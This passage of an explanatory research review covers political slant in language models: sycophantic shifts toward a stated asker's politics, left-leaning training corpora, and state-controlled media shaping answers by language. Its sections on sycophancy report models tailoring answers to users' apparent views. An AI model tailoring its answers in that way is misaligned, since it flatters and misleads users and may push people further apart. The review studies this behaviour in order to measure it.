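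These scores also go out of date. In the 2025 study, people rated models from eight companies, and those from xAI, which makes Grok, ranked as the second most left-leaning. A year later, Stray and colleagues found Grok about even, and in Sweden a newer version was the most conservative of the six models. The three studies used different methods, so the size of the change is uncertain, but a score for one version does not reliably predict the score for the next. AI companies also test their own models, but Stray and colleagues complain that the companies disclose few details.

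### Who the model takes the asker to be

All these methods treat slant as a property of the model, but Törnberg and Schimmel suspected that the scores partly measure sycophancy, a model's tendency to fit its answers to the user's apparent beliefs or wishes. Survey researchers face a similar problem with human respondents, who answer differently depending on who interviews them.

To test this, researchers added one sentence before each of the 500 Pew questions with the widest gap between the parties and before each question in the two quizzes. One version read, "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." In another, the asker was a progressive Democrat. The questions and answer options stayed the same. Together with the first round, the experiment produced 30,990 responses.

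| Stated asker | Share of the 500 questions on which a model was closer to Democrats |
|---|---|
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| None | 70–77% |
| University researcher auditing AI | Within 5 points of "None" |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% |

The conservative sentence lowered each model's share by between 28 and 62 percentage points, and all six became closer to Republicans on most of the questions. Five of the six also crossed to the right on the Political Compass Test. GPT-4o stayed on the left, moving from −1.12 to −0.50 on a scale from −2 to +2. The progressive sentence had much less effect. The average shift to the right was about eight times the shift to the left, measured in Wasserstein distance.

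Törnberg and Schimmel attribute the imbalance to the default prompt, which they argue already suggests a left-leaning asker. When they asked the models to describe who was probably asking, 94% of the descriptions were of a researcher, pollster or academic, usually because of the multiple-choice format. They then took the 30 most divisive questions and asked which answer this person wanted to hear. With no stated asker, the models named the option that Democrats favour 75% of the time, compared with 87% for a progressive asker and 19% for a conservative one. If the models already fit their answers to a liberal academic, adding a progressive label would change those answers little.

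The main result is solid, since it appeared in all six models and held up in repeated runs, but the explanation is less certain. On a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), the models placed the default asker at 3.9, almost exactly in the middle, which is odd if they were catering to a liberal. A model asked what someone wants to hear might also repeat its default answer. The models furthest to the left by default moved furthest to the right (a correlation of 0.80), which Törnberg and Schimmel take as a sign of accommodation. But there were only six models, and the shift is calculated from the default score, so some correlation would appear even without accommodation.

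The models may also treat "As a conservative Republican" as an instruction to answer like one. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that this probably explains part of the shift.

A person who reveals nothing about their politics will probably still get answers closer to the Democratic position. In a smaller test, the prompt described the asker as "an ordinary American", a retiree or a student doing homework. These descriptions barely changed the answers, while describing the asker as conservative had more than ten times the effect of any of them. The finding that models lean left does not carry over to people who say they are conservative, and an audit with one fixed prompt cannot detect the difference.

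### Wording, opinions and arguments

People can reveal their politics through the terms they use. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues tested ten models on ten topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia, using pairs of questions that differed only in loaded terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Changing the term reversed the side a model took in 16.9% of pairs for the seven open-weight models and 4.2% for the three closed ones. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-6 Luna switched sides in 20.9% of pairs, while the other two closed models did so in at most 0.9%.

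Slanted assumptions had a larger effect than loaded terms. For example, one version of a question about immigration might first mention pressure on public services, and the other economic growth. Answers to paired versions like these differed by an average of 1.14 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.74 for loaded terms. Part of this difference may come from models agreeing with the assumption rather than changing their position on the policy. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues also gave the models short profiles of the user. A stated ideology moved every model they could analyse toward the user's side, while race, gender, age and education had little effect. They excluded Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite from this test because it gave a usable answer only 59% of the time, and it failed more often with conservative profiles, a difference that an average of its completed answers would have hidden.

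One of their results fits poorly with the idea that models have little room to move left. Compared with plain survey questions, wording from the side that liberal profiles also favoured moved the answers by 0.74 points, while wording from the opposite side moved them by only 0.23. In Törnberg and Schimmel's experiment, however, the conservative signal had the larger effect. Both patterns may be real, since the two studies used different signals and questions, but it is too early to conclude that models always adapt more to conservatives.

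In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) distinguished the effect of a user's political identity from that of the user's stated opinion. They gave 13 models short news items with evidence for both sides, such as one about new air-quality rules that raised both investment in renewable energy and manufacturers' costs. They then added a description of a political type, a first-person opinion, or both. Some models responded more to the description and others more to the opinion, and a model's response to one did not reliably predict its response to the other. The two together usually moved the answer by less than the sum of their separate effects. Fu and colleagues also assigned five of the models a political persona in the system prompt, which changed their starting positions but did little to stop them from adapting to the user.

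In *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*, Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues (2026) found that models were more receptive to left-wing users than to right-wing users, a difference that sycophancy alone would not explain. They replayed 5,376 debates from the website Debate.org, with a model in place of the original opponent. By the fifth turn, the models accepted the arguments of left-wing users 39.0% of the time and those of right-wing users 15.5% of the time.

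Left-wing users usually defend left-wing positions, so this could simply be agreement with those positions. Elbouanani and colleagues therefore ran nearly 150,000 further conversations with simulated users, many of whom had to defend an assigned side. A left-wing user might oppose a tax increase because it burdens workers, and a right-wing user because the state should do less. When left-wing and right-wing users defended the same position, the models were still 13.6 percentage points more likely to accept the left-wing user's argument. The gap remained when users from both sides took part in the same conversation, where a model cannot agree with everyone.

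However, these models were responding to arguments, not labels, so the result may mean that they find left-wing reasons more convincing, whoever gives them. Elbouanani and colleagues tested only Qwen and Llama models, and some of the judges were models from the same families. The study also found that the preference depends on training data. After further training on Grokipedia articles, the preference disappeared in one model and slightly reversed in another, while further training on the matching Wikipedia articles left it in place.

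### From a score to what users see

A slant score describes how one version of a model answered a particular set of questions, in a particular format, for the kind of person the prompt suggested was asking. Törnberg and Schimmel recommend that audits vary the stated asker and report both the default score and how much the answers change. Two models with the same default score could differ greatly in how much their answers change from one user to another.

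Suppose a model is closer to Democrats on 75% of questions when it knows nothing about the user, on 90% when the user is openly progressive, and on 30% when the user is openly conservative. If 60% of users reveal nothing and the rest divide equally, the average is

$$0.6\times 75 + 0.2\times 90 + 0.2\times 30 = 69\%.$$

The average is fairly close to what most of these users see, because most of them reveal nothing about their politics. But it hides the fact that the conservatives and the progressives mostly get answers that agree with them. Under the fifth premise, the default lean is a common push, so its effect adds up across users. Adaptation pushes people toward the views they already hold, so it could move their views further apart while hardly changing the average.

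The tests described here cannot provide these percentages, because they do not record how many users reveal their politics or how they do it. Most of the tests also use a single question with no conversation history. Bruinsma says in the Chalmers press release that regular users differ because their earlier conversations can become part of the context, and that the team plans to study this next. Measuring the slant that people receive would require access to their own accounts and conversations.

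## Political slant inherited from the open web

Audits of finished models can detect a lean to the left but not its source. To trace it, researchers must examine the training data, which most companies keep secret. Ceron and colleagues therefore studied three models with public corpora: Olmo 3, Falcon 2 (from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi) and Pythia (from the research group EleutherAI). They chose models whose corpora do not overlap, so a lean in all three cannot come from one shared source. No government directed the choice of text, so any slant in it is probably structural.

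### What the corpora contain

Ceron and colleagues drew random samples of up to 500,000 documents from each collection, leaving out code, mathematics and anything not in English. They used two mid-sized language models to label each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. They instructed the models to consider partisan terms (such as "death tax" and "estate tax"), agreement with Democratic or Republican positions, and which aspects of an issue the text emphasised or omitted. If one model labelled a document left- or right-leaning and the other labelled it neutral, they used the left or right label. The neutral label covered both even-handed political writing and text with no politics in it.

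| Collection | Use | Documents analysed | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left per right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Olmo 3, main pretraining | 473,837 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Olmo 3, end of pretraining | 188,107 | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2, pretraining | 194,335 | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 174,849 | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
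| Example answers | Olmo 3, post-training | 144,927 | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| Pairs of better and worse answers | Olmo 3, post-training | 223,736 | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

Only about one in twenty documents in the pretraining corpora had a political lean, and about one in forty in the post-training data. But the political documents in the post-training data were much more one-sided. One common topic among the example answers has keywords such as "harmful", "stereotypes" and "respectful", so some of the documents labelled left-leaning may be polite replies to offensive requests rather than arguments about policy.

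The classifier found 59% of the left-leaning articles and 75% of the right-leaning ones in a set of 2,923 American news articles that people had already labelled. Its "left" labels were correct 83% of the time and its "right" labels 80%. Ceron and colleagues warn that their figures may understate the amount of left-leaning text because the classifier missed more of it than of right-leaning text.

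The classifier could also have erred in the other direction, by labeling neutral documents as left-leaning. It did better on 145 documents from Olmo's own corpus, finding 81% of the left-leaning ones and 89% of the right-leaning ones, but this test included no neutral documents. About 94% of Dolma 3 is neutral. If the classifier mistook just 2% of those documents for left-leaning ones, the mistakes would make up about half of the left-leaning total.

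In the three corpora that record web addresses, left-leaning outlets supplied 80–86% of the slanted documents matched to a list of 94 popular American news outlets. However, 74 of the 94 outlets (79%) were left-leaning to begin with, so this adds little evidence of a skew. The direction of the skew is still fairly convincing because it appears in all six collections, but the exact ratios are much less certain.

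### How closely the models match their data

Ceron and colleagues next compared the stances in the data with those of the models on eight policy issues, including welfare, migration and environmental protection. A further language model judged whether documents supported or opposed each policy. If $S$ documents support a policy and $O$ oppose it, the data's stance is

$$\frac{S-O}{S+O}.$$

In RefinedWeb, for example, 658 documents supported a larger welfare state and 310 opposed it, which gives a score of 0.36. The researchers scored the models on a similar scale using 239 statements from voter quizzes in seven European countries. They gave each model 72 versions of every statement and collected 30 answers to each version.

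The correlation between data and model averaged 0.88. It was 0.91–0.96 across the stages of Olmo 3 and 0.88 for Falcon 2. For Pythia it was 0.66, which was not statistically significant, partly because many of its answers were unusable. Olmo's base model already leaned the same way as the finished model on each issue, although often weakly, and post-training mostly strengthened those leanings. Olmo was the only one of the three with public data for every stage, so this pattern might not hold for other models.

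The 0.88 correlation between models' positions and the balance of opinion in their data is weaker evidence of copying than it seems, because the way the issues are scored inflates it. Support is the left-wing position on four of the issues and the right-wing position on the other four, and every corpus leaned left on all eight. Suppose a corpus scores 0.4 on the first four issues and −0.4 on the rest, while a model scores 0.8 and −0.8. Their scores have a correlation of 1, although all they share is a left-wing lean.

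The four pretraining corpora also correlate with one another at 0.96 on average, so a model would probably match a corpus it had never seen almost as well as its own. The agreement between models and data extends somewhat beyond the general lean, since stances on law and order were weak in most of both. But with only eight issues, one or two unusual ones can change the result a lot. Ceron and colleagues also state that their correlations do not establish cause, because they did not alter any data.

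*Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (Lerner and Yvon, 2026) provides better evidence that pretraining leaves a political imprint. It measures how well models predict text from different parties, rather than asking the models for opinions. Its main measure, perplexity, is lower when a text is easier to predict. A perplexity of 20 means the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between 20 equally likely words.

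Researchers ranked five families of parties by how predictable their election programmes were to five base models and their post-trained versions, in ten languages. On a scale from 0 (always the least predictable) to 4 (always the most predictable), social democrats scored 3.0–3.3, while nationalist and radical-right parties scored 0.4–0.8. In a separate test on speeches from the European Parliament, perplexity before and after post-training correlated at 0.97 or more across the political groups, so whatever made some parties harder to predict was already present in the base models.

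In the European Parliament, models predicted text from the main centre-left and centre-right groups most easily and had more difficulty with the Greens, so the pattern is not a simple preference for the left. A model can also predict a slogan well without endorsing it. The difference still has practical effects, because models tended to produce worse translations of speeches from the groups whose text they predicted poorly.

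Bladon and Bent's near-neutral base models suggest that models do not always inherit a political lean from their data. One of them, Qwen 2.5, had learned mainly from Chinese text. Post-training can also hide a lean. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) reports that pushing a model's internal activity in a partisan direction made the base version's text partisan, while the post-trained version still wrote balanced text. The paper argues that the partisan structure remains inside the post-trained model. An internal score shifted by the same amount in both versions, but its formula guarantees this, so the equal shift is not independent evidence for that claim.

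### Experiments that change the data

To show that the data cause the lean, researchers would need to train several models from scratch with the same design, computing budget and post-training, and vary only the political mix of the data. One model might get two left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one, another the reverse, and a third equal numbers. The documents on each side would have to match in topic, type of source and quality of writing. Otherwise a difference in any of these could explain the result. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) raises this problem for claims about training data in general. Repeated runs of each mix would show how much models differ by chance. If stances moved steadily with the mix and the difference remained after post-training, the data would be a cause.

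*Rewriting History* (2025) describes a method for testing how training data affects the facts a model learns, which involves adding or removing documents that mention a fact, retraining the model, and checking whether it learns the fact. The changes had a consistent effect, but adding documents did not guarantee that a model learned a fact, and removing them did not always prevent it. If the same method were used to study political slant, finding no effect would therefore mean little unless the changes to the training mix were large.

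Researchers have mostly used the cheaper approach of training an existing model further on slanted text. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) did this with RoBERTa and GPT-2, two small models from 2019. They collected left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning text from news sites and the forum site Reddit, removed hateful posts, and trained a separate copy of each model on each of the six resulting collections. They then gave the models the Political Compass Test, scoring each axis from −10 to 10.

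The models generally shifted toward the political leaning of the text they were trained on. In the most striking case, RoBERTa went from 2.97 to −3.03 on the social axis after training on left-leaning Reddit posts. Most shifts were small, however. On the social axis, training on news moved RoBERTa by an average of 0.64 points, and training on Reddit posts moved it by 1.60. Neither more text nor more passes through it pushed the model to the extremes.

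The same training also affected tasks with no obvious connection to voting. When detecting hate speech, the versions trained on left-leaning text were slightly better at recognising attacks on Black people, while those trained on right-leaning text were slightly better at recognising attacks on white people. When checking for misinformation, versions trained on one side's text tended to be stricter with the other side's media.

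The experiment by Elbouanani and colleagues uses more closely matched texts, because its Wikipedia and Grokipedia versions cover the same 52,304 articles. After training on Wikipedia, the smaller model's preference for left-wing users' arguments was 13.1 percentage points and the larger model's was 8.6. After training on Grokipedia, the figures were −1.2 and 0.1.

This is good evidence that training text can change how a model responds to political arguments. It does not show which feature of the text was responsible, because the two encyclopedias also differ in style and sources. The experiment also added the articles after the models' original training. The same articles might have had much less influence if they had been scattered through trillions of words of pretraining text. Other researchers have trained a model further on Chinese state news, with the same limitation.

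The closest thing to a pretraining test of political slant concerns models' general conduct. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes work by Tice and colleagues, who added documents to pretraining that portrayed AI systems as either well-behaved or badly behaved. The models came to behave accordingly, and the effect lasted through post-training. Documents can plausibly shape a model's politics in the same way, though a model may learn more readily from text about AI systems than from people's arguments about tax.

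### Why web text leans left

Olmo's main corpus probably leans left partly because popular American news does too. Ceron and colleagues tested their classifier on articles from the most-visited American news sites of 2019. Human judges had rated 1,148 of these articles as left-leaning and 627 as right-leaning, a ratio of 1.83, close to the 1.77 in Olmo's main corpus. A corpus copied from these sites would therefore lean about as far left as Olmo's does.

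The people who write the web's non-news text are not typical of the population either. Universities, charities and campaign groups publish a great deal of free text, and graduates write much of it. Graduates in the United States now lean toward the Democrats, so this probably adds to the skew, though it is hard to say how much. The age of the text may matter too. Feng and colleagues noticed that early models trained largely on books were more socially conservative than later ones trained on web pages, and suggested that modern web text is more liberal than older books. They acknowledged that human feedback during post-training could explain some of the difference.

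In Ceron and colleagues' samples, left-leaning documents dealt more with minority rights, renewable energy and affordable housing, while right-leaning ones dealt more with taxation, gun laws and Christianity. The ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents therefore depends partly on which subjects people find worth writing about, not only on how many people hold each view.

Crawler blocks are an unlikely cause of the left-leaning slant in pretraining corpora. The blocks spread quickly. *How many news websites block AI crawlers?* found that 48% of the most widely used news sites in ten countries were blocking OpenAI by the end of 2023, with shares ranging from 79% in the United States to 20% in Mexico and Poland. The magazine Fast Company Middle East reports that the share of reputable sites with blocks more than doubled between September 2023 and May 2025. But The Pile and RefinedWeb,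 which have the highest left-to-right ratios of the four pretraining corpora, date from before the blocks spread. Left-leaning outlets also block OpenAI more often than right-leaning ones do, so blocking should make newer corpora less left-leaning. The lower ratios in Olmo 3's data are consistent with this, but its developers also filtered their text differently.

The evidence on whether quality filters contribute to the left lean is weak and points slightly against it, although they are a plausible cause because they tend to favour the writing of educated people. Dolmino 3 is more heavily filtered than Dolma 3 but has a lower ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning text, and the overall pattern of stances is similar in all four corpora. However, Ceron and colleagues did not measure a raw crawl, so a filtering step common to all the corpora could still have added to the lean.

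Text missing from the training data is harder to study. The three models learned mainly from English text, and the classifier's instructions defined left and right in American terms, so the ratios are little help in judging how a voter in Poland or India would see the corpora. In Lerner and Yvon's tests, the models predicted nationalist parties poorly in most of the ten languages. One possible reason is that those models' training data contains less text from these parties, but their makers do not publish the data, so outsiders cannot check.

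### Whether balancing the corpus would help

Balancing a corpus appears to require only small changes. In the Dolma 3 sample, a developer could equalize the number of left- and right-leaning documents by deleting 7,936 left-leaning ones, or 1.7% of the total. Repeating right-leaning documents would also balance the sample, without removing any text. If the data cause models' political lean, either change would reduce it for every user.

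But the developer would have to rely on a classifier to find the documents. If the error rates from the news test hold for the whole corpus, the sample would contain about 25,600 left-leaning documents, of which the classifier missed 10,500, and about 10,900 right-leaning ones. After the deletions, about 19,000 left-leaning documents would remain. The corpus would be balanced according to the classifier, but the true ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents would still be about 1.7 to 1.

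It is unclear what political balance a training corpus should have. A corpus with equal numbers of left-leaning and right-leaning documents could still be one-sided on each issue, if most of the writing on welfare came from the left and most of the writing on guns came from the right. Balancing every issue separately would require someone to list the issues and decide what the two sides are, and on questions of fact it would create false balance. A developer could try to match public opinion instead, but public opinion differs between countries and changes faster than a corpus does.

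Ceron and colleagues ask developers to document what their corpora contain rather than balance all opinions equally, since giving every opinion the same opportunity could extend to apologies for Nazism. Documentation would help outsiders trace a slant but would not reduce it. Feng and colleagues object to filtering because it could amount to censorship and exclude some people from political participation. They propose combining several models with different leanings. In their tests, the combination detected hate speech and misinformation better than the best single model, with an accuracy of 90.2% against 88.8% on one of the hate-speech tests. However, running several models costs more, and those tasks have right answers to score against, unlike a question about rent control.

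Even a perfectly balanced corpus might produce a model that leans left. Fulay and colleagues found a left-leaning preference in reward models trained for truthfulness. The preference remained after they removed explicitly political content, and superficial wording patterns did not explain most of it. Removing political documents from one side would not address a lean that arises from text that isn't openly political.

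*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes keeping the slanted text and labelling it. Its political experiment uses answers written from four viewpoints, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative, and states the viewpoint in each training prompt. The trained model is then given the label "UNBIASED". The idea is that a model that has learned to connect labels with viewpoints will respond to this label by writing more even-handedly. A control model is trained on the same answers with the labels shuffled, to separate the effect of the labels from that of the text.

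Developers who want to rebalance their training data would do better to start with the example answers used in post-training than with the web corpus. These answers are the most lopsided collection that Ceron and colleagues measured, and in their sample the left-leaning documents outnumbered the right-leaning ones by only 2,766. A small team could read that many documents and separate those that argue for a policy from those that only avoid insulting someone.

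## State-controlled media in the training data

A government can influence a language model without having authority over the company that builds it. If officials control what a country's newspapers print, and the newspapers post it online for free, developers elsewhere will collect it with the rest of the web. Waight, Yang and colleagues tested this idea in six studies in *State media control influences large language models* (2026). They changed a model's training data in only one of the studies, so only that one shows causation. In the other five, they looked for signs of the same influence in a public corpus and in commercial models such as ChatGPT and Claude.

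Five of the studies concern China, where the researchers could identify state-coordinated media, meaning news that the government had scripted or selected. They had 530,694 newspaper articles that an earlier project had traced to government scripts, and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches "Xi Jinping Thought". Some of the scripted articles ran in commercial newspapers, so readers could not tell from the newspaper's name who had written them.

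### State text in a Chinese corpus

The researchers first searched CulturaX, a public training corpus derived from Common Crawl, for text that overlapped with the state collection. They compared documents by their runs of five consecutive words. Two documents that each contain 100 different runs and share 20 have a similarity of 0.2, the lowest score that counted as a match. Research assistants checked a sample of pairs just above this threshold and judged that in at least 85.6%, one document had copied the other or both had copied a common source.

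Of 189 million Chinese-language documents, 3.1 million (1.64%) matched text from state-controlled media. Pages about football or the weather matched at about the same rate. Among pages that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the rate ranged from 3.28% to 23.98%, depending on the keyword.

Most matched pages share only some passages with a state article, so 1.64% is the share of documents that contain such text, and the share of words is smaller. However, the search missed some state text because the two collections cover only part of what the Chinese government puts into the news.

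State-coordinated text is far more common in the corpus than text from Chinese Wikipedia. The ratio was about 12 when the researchers searched for copied passages of both by the same method. The team's best-known figure, 41, is a less fair comparison because it sets copied state-coordinated passages found on any website against pages from Wikipedia's own site.

Only 12% of the matched documents came from a known government or news site. The ten sites with the most matches included those of a biotech company, a machine manufacturer and a site for reading novels, and together the ten supplied only about 21,000 of the 3.1 million. A developer who removed every official news site from a crawl would therefore keep most of this text. Waight and colleagues call the process laundering, because a government's message loses its source as it spreads. A language model obscures the source further by rewording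 the message.

Commercial developers keep their training data secret, so the researchers looked for traces of state media in the models' output. They chose 1,000 twenty-word phrases that distinguish the state collection from other Chinese web text, and gave five OpenAI and Anthropic models the first half of each. A completion counted as a match if fewer than 40% of its characters differed from the original second half. The models matched 3% to almost 10% of the phrases, a rate at least as high as for phrases typical of the ordinary Chinese web.

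Many of the state phrases are strings of party slogans, such as the "Four Consciousnesses" and the "Two Upholds". A model could learn these from a foreign newspaper that quotes them, so its ability to complete one does not prove that the developer collected state news. The researchers therefore also tested the models on three-sentence passages chosen at random from widely reprinted scripted articles. The models reproduced some of these too, which is better evidence that the articles themselves were in the training data.

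### Training a model on scripted news

To test whether state text changes a model's answers, the researchers further trained three versions of Llama 2, a 2023 Meta model originally trained on very little Chinese. They trained one version on scripted news, another on unscripted articles from state-controlled newspapers, matched to the scripted ones by topic, year and length, and a third on ordinary Chinese web pages from CulturaX. They then gave all three versions and the original the same post-training in English, and used GPT-4o to compare each version's answers to 144 questions about China with the original's.

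After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time. Unscripted news had a weaker effect, and ordinary web pages had the weakest. The table shows how the versions trained on 64,000 documents answered two of the questions, asked in Chinese.

| Additional training text | "Is China an autocracy?" | Are Chinese local elections fair and just? |
|---|---|---|
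| None | "China is an autocratic country" | "to a certain extent" |
| Ordinary web pages | "China is an autocratic state" | Yes, under a "multi-party system" |
| Unscripted state-controlled news | Not an autocracy, but a "hybrid" | Yes, "but there are also some problems" |
| Scripted news | "China is a democratic country" | Yes, and the government punishes misconduct |

The answers about autocracy become steadily more favourable down the table, but those about elections do not. The version trained on ordinary pages wrongly described China as having a multi-party system, while the version trained on unscripted state-controlled news listed real defects, such as the need for government approval of candidates. Individual answers are erratic, so the result across all 144 questions is better evidence than either example.

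This experiment shows causation, because the versions differed only in the text they were trained on. The matched articles also rule out the possibility that any Chinese news on the same subjects would have had as large an effect. The researchers repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1 and got similar results.

The effect on a commercial model could still be much smaller. In the main version of the experiment, the researchers added only state news, while only about one in 61 Chinese documents in CulturaX contains any. They also added it last, when text has the most influence. The effect shrank when they translated the post-training examples into Chinese, so a developer who does a lot of post-training in Chinese may already be reducing it. The 80% figure measures how often an answer was more favourable, not by how much, although rating each answer on its own gave a result in the same direction.

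The effect was mostly limited to the language of the added text. It was strongest in Chinese, carried over to Japanese and, less strongly, to Korean, and was weaker in English. If commercial models were trained on the same kind of text, their answers should be more favourable to the Chinese government in Chinese than in English.

### The same question in two languages

The researchers tested this preregistered prediction by asking GPT-3.5 political questions in both languages, such as whether Xi Jinping is an autocrat and whether China's National People's Congress is a "rubber stamp". They translated the answers so that both appeared in one language. Nine research assistants, who did not know which language each answer was originally in, then chose the answer that reflected better on its subject.

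On questions about China, the raters chose the answer first written in Chinese 75.3% of the time. On questions about other countries, they did so 52.8% of the time on average, which is close to chance, though they tended to prefer the Chinese-language answer on some of these questions and the English-language one on others.

A larger test used 828 questions about six countries, with language models as judges. The Chinese-language answer about China was more favourable in 68.8% of comparisons for Claude Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. Of each company's two models, the more capable one had the larger gap. Several models were also more favourable to Russia and North Korea in Chinese, but the researchers found no clear preference on the United States or the United Kingdom. Direct control of a model has a stronger effect than any of these language differences,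 since China's DeepSeek-R1 was more favourable to China than GPT-4o on 99% of the prompts.

People might never ask questions like these, so the researchers repeated the test with questions that people had actually asked. They took 822 prompts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and 130 from two Chinese question-and-answer sites, all mentioning Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. Every model again gave more favourable answers in Chinese.

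The researchers estimate that only 1.7% of the Chinese-language conversations in WildChat begin with a request about Chinese politics. In a sample of 98 of these conversations, 46 users wanted a piece of writing, often for school or work, and 29 wanted information or an opinion. State wording may therefore reach more people through writing they ask a model to produce than through its answers to political questions.

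### Press freedom in 37 countries

If control of the media causes the gap, a similar gap should appear in other countries with little press freedom. To test this, the researchers chose 37 countries, including Vietnam, Hungary and Iceland, that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their national language, so most web text in that language comes from one media system. They asked four models 4,941 questions about these countries and their institutions and leaders, in English and in the national language, and compared each country's gap with its score on the World Press Freedom Index.

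The less free a country's press, the more often the answer in the national language was more favourable than the one in English. For the freest countries, the Claude models' answers differed little between the two languages, and in some results they were slightly less favourable in the national language. Five other measures of media freedom gave similar results, although a country's technical ability to censor the internet predicted the gap less well. Using Spanish or Chinese instead of English for the comparison also made little difference, except for Claude Sonnet with Chinese.

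This is only a correlation, and the countries in the sample differ in more than press freedom. The six with the best scores are all Nordic or Baltic, while the ten with the worst, from India to Turkmenistan, are all wholly or mostly in Asia. The two groups also differ in wealth, in how people write about authority, and in how much text their languages have online. The researchers tested one alternative explanation, that some languages produce more polite answers in general, by asking about the United States and China in all 37 languages. If that were the cause, the same pattern should have appeared, and it mostly did not. However, answers in languages from countries with less press freedom were somewhat more favorable to China.

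Almost all the models tested in the paper had been retired by the time it appeared in May 2026, so the researchers reran their tests on newer ones. *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, published in Good Authority, describes the results. In tests of GPT-5.5 covering 38 countries, answers in a country's own language still favoured those in power more where the media were less free. The researchers report that the findings also held for newer versions of Claude and for models from DeepSeek and xAI.

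### Other explanations for the language gap

The gap between languages could have causes other than state media. People in China may write favourably about their government because they approve of it. The Llama experiment is partial evidence against this explanation, since ordinary Chinese web pages changed the model less than scripted news did. But the authorities also influence what ordinary users post, so those pages do not show what people would write without controls.

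Sycophancy is harder to rule out. Törnberg and Schimmel showed that one sentence about the asker can shift a model's answers from one side of American politics to the other. A question in Vietnamese suggests a Vietnamese asker, and a model may have learned that people in Vietnam expect more respectful answers about their leaders. Sycophancy could therefore produce the pattern in all the audits of commercial models, but not the Llama result, because that experiment compared answers to the same questions in the same language. Researchers could test this explanation by asking in English and stating the asker's nationality. If most of the gap reappeared, the language of the training data would matter less than the audits suggest.

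Waight and colleagues' finding also conflicts with Bladon and Bent's finding that Qwen 2.5, despite its mainly Chinese training text, became pro-China only in post-training. The results may differ because Bladon and Bent asked about invented incidents, on which no newspaper had printed an official line. State media repeat set phrases about leaders and institutions, the subjects on which Waight and colleagues found an effect.

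The researchers accept that none of the six studies is decisive, but argue that state control of the media best explains all six. This is a reasonable conclusion about the direction of the effect, but nobody has measured how much of the gap in a commercial model comes from state text, from post-training, or from the model's inferences about the user.

### What censorship removes

Searching training data for state text can find what a government has added, but not the criticism it has deleted. Deleting a small amount of criticism can bias a model as much as adding a large amount of propaganda. Suppose people would freely write 60 favourable pages and 40 critical ones about a leader. A model that reproduced these proportions would be favourable 60% of the time. If censors delete 30 of the critical pages, the favourable share rises to 60 out of 70, or 86%. To get the same result by adding text,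 the government would have to publish 180 more favourable pages, making 240 out of 280.

Western developers who collect Chinese pages take in the effects of censorship even if they filter out all the propaganda, because filtering cannot recover criticism that nobody was allowed to publish. In 2021, two members of the Nature team, Eddie Yang and Margaret Roberts, found that simpler language software trained on Baidu's censored encyclopedia learned different associations for words such as "democracy" than software trained on Chinese Wikipedia. The best available substitute for the missing text is Chinese-language text from outside mainland China, which comes from people with different experiences and opinions.

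The Llama experiment provides little evidence about the effect of deleting text, because the researchers only added it. The audits measure the combined effect of propaganda, censorship and any other differences between the languages.

### State outlets in other languages

Waight and colleagues expect an institution to have the most influence if it publishes a great deal, repeats the same wording, and writes in a language that has little other text and few speakers abroad. The expectation about repeated wording fits Krestnikov's finding that small models learned consistent errors more readily than random ones. An institution can meet all three conditions without bad intentions. Waight and colleagues also found signs that public health agencies influence models in the same way, in a smaller study of official vaccination schedules from more than 59 countries.

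Many languages meet the third condition. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, extracted 118 million articles by state-owned or state-funded outlets from FineWeb, a family of public training corpora. These outlets supplied 17.8% of the corpora's Uyghur pages, 8.3% of the Turkmen and 7.8% of the Belarusian.

Li and colleagues separate state media into editorially independent broadcasters, such as the BBC, and outlets that a government controls. State media supply 7.7% of the pages in Norwegian Nynorsk, none of them from controlled outlets, while in Belarusian controlled outlets supply 59.9% of the state-media pages.

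State outlets' own sites account for only 0.2% of the Chinese pages. The figure for CulturaX is higher, at 1.64%, because it includes copied text on any site. Since 12% of that text was on known government and news sites, and 12% of 1.64% is about 0.2%, the two results are compatible, although the corpora and lists of sites differ.

The share of English state-media pages that came from controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. The first large shift came in 2016, when the number of pages from controlled outlets more than doubled. The second began in late 2024, when pages from independent outlets fell several-fold while those from controlled outlets changed much less. Because of this pattern, Li and colleagues attribute the second shift to publishers blocking crawlers, which would make it another case of structural bias.

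The 93% describes a small part of the data, since all state media together make up less than 1% of the English pages. Their share fell from 0.36% to 0.19% over the period. The researchers applied the outlets' 2025 labels to every earlier year, but the controlled share also rises with the 2022 labels, from 33% to 82%.

State media can also affect answers through retrieval. Li and colleagues asked four older models which country each of 251 disputed territories belongs to, and supplied them with state-media articles. Articles from one country's outlets moved the answers toward that country's claims, most strongly when the articles were in English and aimed at foreigners. On Crimea, for example, Russian outlets write that the peninsula "rejoined Russia", while Ukrainian outlets write that Russia "annexed" it. Giving the models articles from all the claimants reduced the advantage of any one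 government and made the answers more consistent across languages, but these answers agreed least with Wikipedia, which the researchers used as the standard of accuracy.

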